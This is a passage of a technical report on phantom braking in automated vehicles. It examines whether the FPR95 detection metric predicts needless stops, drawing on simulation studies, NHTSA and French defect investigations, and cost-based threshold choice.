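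The stricter test also discarded about 98% of the real objects that the detectors had missed. Most of these misses were probably harmless, since many of the objects were far to the side of the car. But Kaul and colleagues warn that the test can overlook a collision caused by someone changing course.

The shape of the path matters in bends, where the front of a car swings wider than the rear. Pan and colleagues simulated turns at up to 30 km/h with a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path. With a simple four-sided monitoring zone, the car always detected the cylinder, but often too late, and still hit it in 36.1% of trials. With a strip traced by the car's rear corners, it failed to detect the cylinder in 57.7% of trials. Their own zone, which follows the sweep of the whole body, prevented every collision. Simply widening the zone would bring kerbs and parked cars into it.

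The software must then judge how urgent the danger is. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Hiratsuka and colleagues instead calculate the deceleration needed to stop in time:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{c^2}{2\,(d - 2.5 - 0.4c)}$$

Here $d$ is the gap in metres and $c$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.4 seconds for delays and leaves 2.5 metres between the stopped car and the object. The car brakes if the result exceeds 3 m/s², or if there is no longer enough room.

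At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car brakes for a stationary object once it is within about 23 metres. A false object that appears 60 metres ahead therefore has more than three seconds to disappear. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the same rule calls for braking at about 164 metres, but the system only considers objects within 80 metres, so it would brake for any stationary object in its path as soon as it had tracked it. The urgency check can remove many false objects in town but almost none on a motorway, where a sudden stop is more dangerous.

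It can also fail to react to a real hazard at low speed. Pan and colleagues found that their system missed some slow approaches to a stopped vehicle because its two measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact.

### Persistence over frames

Many false alarms last only a frame or two, so software often requires an object to appear in several frames before the car brakes. How well this works depends on what causes the false alarms.

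Suppose a camera records 25 frames a second, or 90,000 an hour, and 1% of them have a false object in the car's path. That gives 900 false frames an hour. If the frames are independent, the chance of three false frames in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Requiring three in a row before braking then leaves about 0.09 false triggers an hour, or one every 11 hours.

Successive frames are rarely independent, because they show nearly the same scene. The table compares three cases, each with 900 false frames an hour.

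| Cause of the false frames | Separate false alarms per hour | Alarms lasting at least three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 891 | 0.09 |
| Flicker, where a false frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another | 450 | 112 |
| 18 shadows, each in view for two seconds | 18 | 18 |

The three-frame rule removes almost every alarm from independent noise, three quarters of those from flicker, and none of those from shadows. FPR95 would be the same in all three cases if the false objects were equally large, because it doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

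The two extra frames take 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 2.4 metres. The delay is longer for a hazard that the detector flags only intermittently. If it flags a distant brick in half of the frames at random, the average wait is two frames for one detection and 14 frames for three in a row. The additional 12 frames take 0.48 seconds, in which the car travels about 14 metres.

The two research systems use similar rules, and both take ten measurements a second. Pan and colleagues require two or three consecutive scans, depending on the type of evidence, but let the car brake at once for a wide object that is already very close. Hiratsuka and colleagues require six measurements in a row, so one missed detection restarts the count. The six measurements span at least half a second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres.

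Neither rule would have removed the longest-lasting errors. Kaul and colleagues describe a false object that stayed more than 20 metres ahead of a moving car for 19 seconds.

### Agreement between sensors

A car can also require a second sensor to confirm an object. Suppose a camera and a lidar each report a false object 1% of the time and catch 95% of real ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the car reports a false object only 0.01% of the time, but it catches only about 90% of real ones. If either sensor alone is enough, the car catches 99.75% of real objects but reports a false one about 2% of the time.

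Lidar is good at ruling out shadows, which have no height, but it may fail to confirm a thin board on the road. Radar gets only weak reflections from materials such as foam and dry wood, so requiring radar to confirm an obstacle could make a car ignore a mattress. Radar also gets strong reflections from metal bridges and signs that pose no danger.

The comparison by Kaul and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off. On nuScenes, two lidar-only systems produced 36,239 and 40,172 false cars, counting each one once for as long as the system tracked it. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, produced 3,440. But it missed 3,865 real cars, compared with 3,252 and 3,554 for the lidar-only systems. BEVFusion merges the data inside a neural network and doesn't require the sensors to agree. All three systems used the same confidence cut-off, which may be stricter for one network than for another,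 so the extra sensor may not explain the whole difference. The comparison did not include radar.

### The decision to brake

Hiratsuka and colleagues measured how tightening several of these filters affected both kinds of error. They replayed recordings of simulated drives, so braking could not change what happened next. Of these drives, 41 ended in a frontal collision and 62 had no incident.

| Filter settings | Collisions where braking began at least 1 second before impact (of 41) | Incident-free drives with false braking (of 62) |
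|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m to each side, full width of the object, 4 measurements | 36 | 38 |
| 1.3 m to each side, middle 70% of the object, 6 measurements | 32 | 22 |
| 1.3 m to each side, middle 40% of the object, 6 measurements | 29 | 19 |
| As above, but braking later | 24 | 15 |

Each tighter setting reduced false braking, but the system also responded in time to fewer collisions. The team chose the third setting, at which the system still braked falsely in almost a third of the incident-free drives.

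Most of the false braking they inspected was for cars parked at the kerb. The detector had recognised the cars correctly, but it outlined them with rectangles. When a parked car is at an angle to the camera, a corner of its rectangle can stick out into the lane even though the car does not. The team therefore used only the middle of each rectangle's lower edge. An obstacle detector with a perfect FPR95 would not have prevented these errors, because they arose after detection.

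In live simulation, the emergency brake reduced the number of scenes in which the car caused a collision from 35 to 12 out of 150, but scenes in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25. The scoring rules did not count rear-end collisions as the car's fault, which made cautious settings look better than they would be on a road. Six of the 12 remaining collisions involved objects about two metres to the side, which entered the narrowed path too late or not at all.

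A developer can also add a delay before braking while the software checks the alarm, as Uber did in its test cars.

### Does a lower FPR95 mean fewer phantom stops?

Calling FPR95 a safety metric because false alarms cause needless braking assumes that a lower FPR95 means fewer phantom stops. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

1. False pixels become false objects.
2. False objects survive the later filters.
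3. The roads in the test set resemble the roads the car drives on.
4. The car uses the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

A detector with no false pixels can't produce false objects. But the number of false objects depends on how the false pixels are arranged, and component counts often rank detectors differently from FPR95. LR is the extreme case, with the worst possible FPR95 on LostAndFound even though almost everything it flags there is part of an obstacle.

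Whether false objects survive depends on where they are and how long they last, and FPR95 measures neither. A new detector could halve its FPR95 by removing specks and flickering edges that the car would have ignored anyway, without changing the number of phantom stops. Conversely, suppose a detector flags a shadow of 50 by 50 pixels in one of every hundred images, each with 810,000 road pixels. The shadow adds only 0.003 percentage points to the false positive rate, but if it lies in the car's lane and stays in view, it could cause every phantom stop the car makes.

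Test roads only partly resemble real ones. RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, snow and night scenes, which supports the assumption that they are alike, but every image contains an obstacle and the dataset excludes the worst weather. The same detector can also have very different FPR95 values on two datasets. How often a car meets each kind of road matters too.

The assumption about the threshold is the easiest to doubt, because nothing requires a car to use the one that catches 95% of obstacle pixels. Detecting half of a tyre's pixels might be enough to brake for it, so an engineer could choose a stricter threshold with far fewer false alarms. The detector with the lowest FPR95 may not be the best one at that stricter threshold. For example, one detector might flag 1% of road pixels at a true positive rate of 95% and 0.5% at 80%, while another flags 2% at 95% and 0.01% at 80%. The first has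 the lower FPR95, but the second would raise far fewer false alarms in a car that used the 80% threshold.

A lower FPR95 is therefore good evidence of fewer phantom stops only when two versions of a detector make the same kinds of errors on roads like those the car uses, one makes fewer of them, and the car's threshold is close to the one in the test. Otherwise it is weak evidence.

### Measuring needless braking directly

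Some researchers avoid these assumptions by scoring the braking itself. Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters in which a target about the size of a pedestrian crossed the path of a car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h. In 93,840 of them, even the earliest possible braking could not have prevented a collision. Of the 34,663 avoidable collisions, the system commanded braking in 26,276, or 75.8%. It also commanded braking in 799 of the 71,497 harmless crossings, or 1.1%.

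All of these encounters involved a real target. The researchers added random errors to its measured position and speed but did not simulate shadows or other false objects. The 799 commands therefore came from misjudging whether the vehicle would hit a real target, and the 1.1% doesn't include phantom braking that starts with a false detection.

The simulation also had unusually few harmless crossings, about two for every avoidable collision, so 97% of the braking commands in these two groups were correct. If a car on the road encountered 1,000 harmless crossings for every avoidable collision, only about 6% of the commands would be correct at the same error rates, because of the same kind of imbalance that makes pixel precision so low on a road.

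The system did far better when a vehicle ahead braked, missing only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that simulation had just 18 harmless cases, four of which triggered braking, so it provides almost no evidence about false alarms. Pan and colleagues accepted more missed crossings to keep needless stops rare, because the car's main driving system is supposed to react first.

Kaul and colleagues measure how much braking a false object would demand, without running any braking software. For each frame, they calculate the deceleration needed to avoid the object:

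$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t)}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ is the distance and $t$ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. False Speed Reduction is the average deceleration multiplied by the time the false object lasts. In one scene, a false object that lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds, and required a gentle 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames and scored 9.5 m/s.

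The score ranks persistent false objects above brief ones, which FPR95 can't do. But it doesn't predict how much a car would slow down. The highest score on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, far above the speed of any of the cars. A brief demand for hard braking can also score lower than a long, gentle one, even though it may be more dangerous to the driver behind. For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues use a separate score, the hardest braking that the object would have required at any moment.

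Between 76% and 93% of false objects on nuScenes were rated as safe, depending on the detector and vehicle type. A simple count of false objects would therefore greatly overstate needless braking.

*HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) measured false braking for pedestrians. It added realistic human movements to CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested automated driving systems on 110 routes. The false positive braking rate, which is the share of braking events that occur when no pedestrian is crossing, was 33% for InterFuser and 12% for TransFuser. But InterFuser had fewer collisions, with 5.24 per kilometre compared with TransFuser's 7.43, though both rates would be disastrous on a real road.

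Despite its name, the false positive braking rate is a false discovery rate, because it divides false braking by all braking. A false positive rate would divide false braking by all the occasions when the car should not have braked. If two cars each brake needlessly ten times an hour, but one also brakes correctly 90 times and the other only ten times, their false positive braking rates are 10% and 50%.

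When Ramesh and colleagues made all the pedestrians stand idle, InterFuser's rate rose to 63.9%. In one case, it stopped for 12 seconds because of a pedestrian who was not going to cross. A detector that flagged the pedestrian would have been correct, since the pedestrian was actually there, but the prediction of what they would do was wrong.

The rates can also be high for systems that detect ordinary vehicles and people. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted braking episodes on three sets of recorded drives, treating an episode as false if nothing in the labelled scene required braking. The paper's method places imaginary objects around the car to find where one would change the braking decision, then examines those parts of the image at higher resolution. It had the best overall balance of false and missed episodes, but on average only 64.0% of its braking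 episodes were justified, and it braked in 64.8% of the episodes that required it.

In simulation, the same method reduced unnecessary hard braking from 3.97 to 3.07 times per drive, compared with processing the whole image at high resolution. It also missed slightly fewer necessary braking episodes, 0.28 per drive instead of 0.33. Better selection of which parts of the image to process can evidently reduce both errors, which changing a threshold can't do.

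Extra training can increase needless braking. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model planned paths for recorded scenes without driving them, and extra training raised the share of collision-free plans from 55.9% to 74.0%. But the model's unnecessary braking rate in matched control scenes also rose, to 12.8%, an increase the evaluation would have missed without those scenes.

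*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights missed objects by how soon a collision might occur and how badly it might injure someone, but its score doesn't measure needless braking.

No published study appears to measure both FPR95 and braking errors for the same obstacle detector. Shoeb and colleagues observed in 2025 that little research had examined how OOD segmentation affects a car's planning.

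*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closest to linking FPR95 to braking. It tests a program that warns of collisions, reports the share of collisions the program catches at a 10% false positive rate, and lets the program trigger the brakes in simulation. But the positives are future collisions, not obstacle pixels, and the braking threshold is set where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin, not at a 95% true positive rate.

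A direct test would connect several obstacle detectors to the same braking software, run them on many hours of ordinary driving, and check whether those with a lower FPR95 caused fewer needless stops.

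## Phantom braking in reported cases

Nobody has published a test that links obstacle detectors to brakes, so the best evidence about phantom braking on real roads comes from defect investigations, most of which have not established a cause. The only confirmed cause is a communication fault between two computer chips, which measuring FPR95 could not have revealed. The case most likely to involve a camera error is Tesla's cruise control, because many drivers mentioned shadows on the road, but investigators didn't confirm it.

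The vehicles in these cases may not compute anomaly scores. Measuring FPR95 could have revealed the problem beforehand only if the camera software misclassified ordinary road as an obstacle and the test images included that kind of road.

### Tesla's cruise control

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Complaints to the agency had begun to rise the previous November, reaching 99 by the end of the year and 314 by mid-February. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then it had about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, most of them from Tesla's own files, and had identified no collisions, according to the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

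In a typical complaint, a car at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The average deceleration could therefore have been from 1.5 m/s², which is gentle braking, to 8.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

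NHTSA concluded that the gap between the braking cars and the vehicles behind them didn't shrink enough to cause a collision. If a car loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds and the driver behind doesn't react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, then by another 9 metres in each second after that. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres, but one following half a second behind has only 16. The low risk of a collision therefore depended partly on drivers pressing the accelerator quickly.

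The finding does not extend to automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA's earlier *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, included unnecessary emergency braking in its definition of the alleged defect. NHTSA also stated that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that it may take further action.

Many drivers reported that the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. A camera error could explain this, since detectors can mistake shadows for obstacles. But sunshine and shadows are common on motorways. To show that they caused the braking, investigators would need to know how often the same cars passed similar shadows without slowing, and NHTSA does not give that figure.

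Even if shadows were the cause, a benchmark could easily have missed the problem. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow once a month, for two seconds, and its owner drives 30 hours a month. At 25 frames a second, the camera records 2.7 million frames a month, and 50 of them, or one in 54,000, come from the false alarm. A random sample of 327 frames, the size of RoadObstacle21, would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. Benchmark makers choose their images deliberately, which makes including such a frame more likely, but a detector could still have an excellent FPR95 and brake needlessly every month.

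NHTSA also found that the timing of some of the complaint and field data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar may previously have kept the cameras' false detections from triggering the brakes. In that case, removing it would have increased phantom braking without changing the camera detector's FPR95. Another possible explanation is that the camera software made new errors, which FPR95 doesn't measure, when it had to estimate distances and speeds without radar.

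Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Part of the decline may reflect less publicity, because complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Still, a decline this large suggests that Tesla fixed much of the problem. The updates would have lowered FPR95 only if they improved what the cameras detected, rather than making the cars slower to brake for it, and NHTSA doesn't explain which they did.

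The 2024 letter refers to 148 video clips of slowdowns judged to be false positives, and asks Tesla for the speed, duration and deceleration in each. It also asks what target the car had detected in each reported incident. This evidence could settle the question, since engineers could run a camera detector on the clips and check whether it flagged bare road just before the car slowed. The closing summary includes neither the clips nor a list of targets.

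### A recall with a known cause

Tesla's recall 21V-846 concerned automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, not cruise control. Late on 23 October 2021, the company sent new firmware to drivers with early access to Full Self-Driving Beta. The next morning, owners began to report false warnings and emergency braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with NHTSA, attributes the fault to a loss of communication between the two chips in the car's computer. One chip slept while the parked car was in a standby mode, such as Sentry Mode, and the new firmware could cause this loss when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently. This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger a warning or the brakes.

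The fault therefore began outside perception but corrupted its output. The cameras could have correctly detected a vehicle while its motion was misjudged. A speed error is enough to make a car brake. Under the braking rule that Hiratsuka and colleagues used in simulation, a vehicle 50 metres ahead and moving at the same speed requires no braking. If the software wrongly estimates that the gap is closing at 20 m/s, the required deceleration rises to 5.1 m/s², above the rule's limit of 3 m/s².

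Measuring FPR95 would not have revealed this, because the metric doesn't depend on vehicle speeds and researchers measure it on stored images, without waking a car from standby. A detector with a perfect FPR95 could still have caused emergency braking.

Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault on the day the reports arrived and began sending out a fix on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries. The fault was probably easy to reproduce because it depended on the state of the car, which engineers can recreate in a garage. A false alarm caused by a certain shadow at a certain time of day would be much harder to find.

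### Daimler's trucks

Phantom braking in trucks appears to have done more harm. In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, after reports that their automatic emergency braking systems had activated with no apparent obstruction ahead. In October 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall.

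The investigation covers about 250,000 trucks. By the time NHTSA upgraded it, the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) listed reports on 347 of the trucks, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 that alleged an injury and one with a fatality. The accompanying table lists one fatal incident but no deaths, possibly because the manufacturer's reports did not include casualty numbers. Daimler Truck North America told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce speed by about 5 mph.

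The trucks also allow an unusually close comparison of AEB systems, because the same models were built with different ones. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system fail at similar rates, according to NHTSA, while trucks with Wabco's OnGuard system have a significantly lower claim rate. This makes the truck itself an unlikely cause. A software fault in a single Detroit Assurance version is also unlikely, unless it carried over to later versions. OnGuard may detect obstacles more accurately, or it may brake less readily and miss more real hazards, which wouldn't show up in claims about needless braking.

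NHTSA describes the problem as the AEB system inaccurately identifying an object. This suggests a perception error but doesn't show which sensor was responsible. A camera's FPR95 would be relevant only if the camera, rather than the radar, produced the false object.

### Why complaint counts are not accident rates

Tesla's cruise control has far more reports per vehicle than Daimler's trucks, but none of its reports involved a crash. The table also includes Honda's Insight and Passport, which NHTSA is investigating for false AEB activations.

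| Case | Vehicles | Reports | Reports per vehicle | Crashes | Crashes per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 | 3.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Tesla recall | 11,728 | 39 | 0.33% | 0 | 0% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 0.16% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 0.14% | 24 | 7% |

By these figures, a Tesla was 27 times as likely as a truck to generate a report. However, NHTSA counted each truck once, even if its driver reported several incidents, and it doesn't seem to have done so for the Teslas. Its Tesla summary gives 3,547 as a "count of unique VINs" (vehicle identification numbers), so the 25,900 reports appear to have come from 3,547 cars, about seven per car. If so, 0.5% of the Teslas had at least one report, less than four times the share of trucks.

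Neither comparison gives a rate per mile. If the average truck drove six times as far as the average Tesla, the difference per mile would be six times the difference per vehicle. The periods also differ, since the oldest trucks had been on the road for about eight years when NHTSA counted their reports, and the Teslas for at most about five and a half. AEB also monitors the road throughout every journey, while the Tesla reports cover only the time when a driver had cruise control or a similar feature on.

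Many drivers never report phantom braking, and the share who do probably varies by vehicle. A private owner frightened by a sudden slowdown may complain to the manufacturer. A truck driver may tell only the company that owns the truck, or nobody if the truck slowed by just 5 mph.

Selective reporting also distorts the share of reports that involve a crash. Suppose truck drivers report every crash but only one in 100 activations without a crash. The 323 reports without a crash would then represent 32,300 activations, and crashes would make up less than 0.1% of activations, even though they make up 7% of reports. A crash that follows sudden braking may also have other causes, such as a driver following too closely.

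Because of the same bias toward reporting crashes, their absence from the 25,900 Tesla reports is fairly strong evidence that the slowdowns rarely caused one. The trucks' 24 crash reports are reason enough to treat false AEB activations as more dangerous than the Tesla slowdowns, even if some of the crashes had other causes.

### Honda's emergency braking

Honda has the most crash reports in these investigations. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected AEB activation in an estimated 1.73 million CR-Vs and Accords after receiving 278 complaints, six of them involving crashes (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in April 2024 and added newer model years. By then it had 1,294 consumer complaints, including 31 crashes and 50 reports of injuries, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and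 CR-V vehicles*. Including Honda's reports, NHTSA listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport began in March 2024 and became an engineering analysis in January 2025. After removing duplicates, NHTSA had 475 reports, including three crashes that allegedly injured eight people. Both Honda investigations appear to still be open, and neither has established a cause.

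Honda explained the Insight and Passport reports by saying that some customers may not have understood AEB and its limits, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Dealers couldn't reproduce the braking and told customers it was "normal AEB operation".

If Honda is right, some cars may have braked for real objects that their drivers considered harmless, such as a vehicle turning out of the lane. The detection would then be correct, and any error would be in predicting a collision, so FPR95 would not count it. But a dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because a false alarm may depend on a particular bridge, bend or angle of the sun that a technician is unlikely to encounter on a short test drive.

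### The French complaints

French authorities are investigating phantom braking ("freinages fantômes") in cars from several manufacturers. According to *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question to the government from the member of parliament Romain Daubié, a car on the A40 motorway braked from 130 km/h to a stop within seconds in April 2025, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

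In what appears to be the same case, The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* quotes the driver as saying that the day was clear, no cars were nearby, and her car lost speed "over three seconds". Stopping from 120 km/h in that time would require a deceleration of 11 m/s², more than most road cars can achieve, so the stop probably took longer. This shows how rough drivers' figures can be, perhaps including those in the Tesla complaints, but it doesn't cast doubt on the braking itself.

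The Transport Ministry's vehicle surveillance service has been running technical tests since August 2025. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, the tests cover software failures, badly calibrated sensors and weather that might disrupt sensor signals. The service also collects drivers' accounts through an online form, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*.

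Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reported at the end of June that several drivers had begun a group legal action in Aix-en-Provence. Topalidou's *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (2026) reports that there are eleven plaintiffs. In The Connexion's *French driving updates* (2026), one reported that her Ford Focus stopped abruptly on a motorway at around 100 km/h, and another that her Dacia Sandero braked repeatedly before stopping. The manufacturers dispute that there is a widespread defect.

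The inquiry still had no published result in the summer of 2026. On 1 September, Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026) reported that a drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, had criticised the government for responding too slowly. Germany's federal vehicle authority has asked manufacturers for detailed reports and may order recalls, according to the Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring.

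The French complaints involve several makes, so a bug in one company's software probably can't explain them all, although different manufacturers may buy parts from the same supplier. The cars have both radar and cameras, so a false detection could come from either sensor or from the software that combines them.

### Sorting the causes

Only the Tesla recall has a confirmed cause. The evidence on Tesla's cruise control points towards the cameras, and the other causes remain unknown.

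| Case | Cause | Type of cause | Could a camera's FPR95 have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control | Unconfirmed; shadows and the removal of radar are possible factors | Probably camera perception | Perhaps, if the test included enough similar shadows |
| Tesla recall | Communication fault between two chips | Software fault | No |
| Daimler trucks | Not established | Unknown | Only if the camera produced the false objects |
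| Honda CR-V and Accord | Not established | Unknown | Only if the camera produced the false objects |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Not established; Honda suggests that drivers misunderstood AEB | Unknown | Not if the objects were real |
| French complaints | Under investigation | Unknown, possibly several | Only for those that began with a camera error |

No fault in radar or sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) has been confirmed in any of these cases. Such faults may well be among the unknown causes, since metal bridges and signs reflect radar strongly. A camera detector could correctly leave every pixel of a bridge unflagged while the radar detected an obstacle, and the camera detector's FPR95 would be the same whether or not the truck braked.

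The reported cases are not evidence that a high FPR95 causes phantom braking, but they don't rule it out. Drivers can usually report only that the road looked empty, which is consistent with a camera error, a radar reflection or a wrong speed estimate. Telling these apart requires the car's record of what it detected and which sensor detected it.

Drivers rarely have access to that record. Daubié explained to the government that in France, manufacturers usually make the data readable only with their own tools, and an owner who wants to prove a defect needs the manufacturer's cooperation or a court-ordered examination. After the motorway crash that The Connexion described, the police asked for a technical appraisal, but the prosecutor's office declined because nobody had died.

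## Choosing between missed hazards and unnecessary stops

Developers can usually reduce unnecessary braking, whatever its cause, by raising the threshold for braking, but the car will then miss more hazards. The number of extra misses worth accepting depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often hazards occur, and FPR95 takes neither into account.

### Finding the cheapest threshold

Suppose a car goes through a series of encounters, each with something in its path that may or may not be a hazard. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a formula for the expected cost of such decisions. In this report's terms, the cost per encounter is

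$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,C_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of encounters that are hazards, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing a hazard, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of an unnecessary stop. Both rates are calculated per encounter, not per pixel.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the true positive rate by $\Delta\mathrm{TPR}$, which saves $\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR}$. It also raises the false positive rate by $\Delta\mathrm{FPR}$, which adds $(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{stop}}\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}$. The cost is lowest where the saving and the addition are equal:

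$$\frac{\Delta\mathrm{TPR}}{\Delta\mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{C_{\text{stop}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which is normally steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls. When needless stops are very harmful or hazards are rare, the right side is large and the best threshold is high. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, negatives outnumber positives five to one. The slope at the best threshold is 5 if both errors are equally bad, and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

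The same detector can therefore need different thresholds on different roads. The numbers in this example are invented. On a motorway, one encounter in 10,000 is a hazard, and a miss does as much harm as 100 needless stops, because stopping suddenly in fast traffic is dangerous. On a city street, one encounter in 100 is a hazard, and a miss does as much harm as 400 needless stops, because a stop at low speed is less dangerous. The best slopes are about 100 for the motorway and 0.25 for the city. The table shows the total harm per million encounters, measured in needless stops.

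| True positive rate | False positive rate | Cost on the motorway | Cost in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 2,800 | 800,800 |
| 95% | 0.93% | 9,800 | 209,200 |
| 99% | 4.7% | 47,100 | 86,500 |
| 99.9% | 18% | 180,000 | 182,200 |

At an 80% true positive rate on the motorway, the car misses 20 of 100 hazards, for a penalty of 2,000, and makes 800 needless stops. Raising the true positive rate to 95% adds 15 percentage points, while the false positive rate rises by 0.85 points, a slope of about 18. That slope is too low to justify the change on the motorway but more than high enough in the city, where going further to 99% is also worthwhile.

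The 95% setting is the least harmful of the four only if the best slope is between about 1.1 and 18. On this motorway, that means one miss would have to be as bad as between about 570 and 9,400 needless stops. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 needless stops should choose the 99% setting even there, so the answer depends heavily on a number that is hard to estimate.

By the same reasoning, if a miss is $\lambda$ times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake in any single encounter where the probability of a hazard is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of a missed collision that is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which would justify an alarm at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. On the invented motorway, the car should brake at about 1%. An anomaly score can be used this way only after it has been converted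 into a reliable probability, meaning that about one in 100 encounters rated at 1% is a real hazard.

### Fixing one error rate instead

Developers who can't agree on how to weigh missed hazards against unnecessary stops can set a limit on one error and minimise the other. This is the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Provost and Fawcett describe its usual form, which maximises the true positive rate while keeping false positives below a limit. With FPR95, developers instead require a true positive rate of at least 95% and minimise false positives.

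Safety monitors can limit either missed hazards or false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tuned a driver-warning system so that it would miss no more than a chosen share of unsafe situations. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead limits how often a monitor raises an alarm during a robot's successful runs.

Limiting one type of error doesn't require estimating how harmful each type is, but it places no limit on the other. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this with a detector that draws boxes around familiar objects. They allowed it to miss 20% of objects and set a separate threshold for each kind of weather or light. The detector raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in a collection of bad-weather photographs, and 43 to 117 per image at night in another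 collection. Keeping the threshold from clear days would have avoided many of these false alarms, but the detector would have missed 28% to 36% of the objects.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that uses a camera to confirm what the radar detects. At its threshold, the system catches 99.4% of obstacles overall. About 77% of its confirmations were correct by day but only 27% in the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces caused more false confirmations. Some of the drop could also come from a smaller share of real obstacles in the evening recordings.

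Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and applying the $1/(1+\lambda)$ rule to each detection. The number of misses would then vary with the weather too, so they plan to add a limit on misses. They describe how they will test the rule on images that were not used to fit it.

### When two detectors' curves cross

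As an earlier example showed, the detector with the lower FPR95 can raise more false alarms than another at a stricter threshold. It can also do worse at a looser one. The curves of these two invented detectors cross twice:

| True positive rate | False positive rate, detector A | False positive rate, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% | 20% | 5% |

Detector A has half the FPR95 of detector B, but B has a lower false positive rate at true positive rates of 80% and 99%. With the costs from the earlier example, B is the better choice both on the motorway and in the city. On the motorway, B's lowest-cost setting costs 2,500 per million encounters, compared with 7,000 for A. In the city, the figures are 89,500 for B and 209,900 for A.

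Published scores show that real curves also cross. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), one method is at least as good as another along the whole ROC curve if and only if it is at least as good along the whole precision-recall curve. A detector that was better everywhere would therefore have both a lower FPR95 and a higher average precision. If the two scores rank a pair of detectors differently on the same images, the detectors' curves must cross.

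FPR95 and average precision can rank detectors differently. On RoadObstacle21, Mu and colleagues report that their detector has a lower FPR95 than UNO (0.07% compared with 0.20%) but a lower average precision (90.6% compared with 93.2%). Similarly, adding *OoDDINO* to RbA reduced FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 from 11.6% to 7.7% but lowered average precision from 90.9% to 85.6%. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) calls an advantage over only part of the curve "local dominance".

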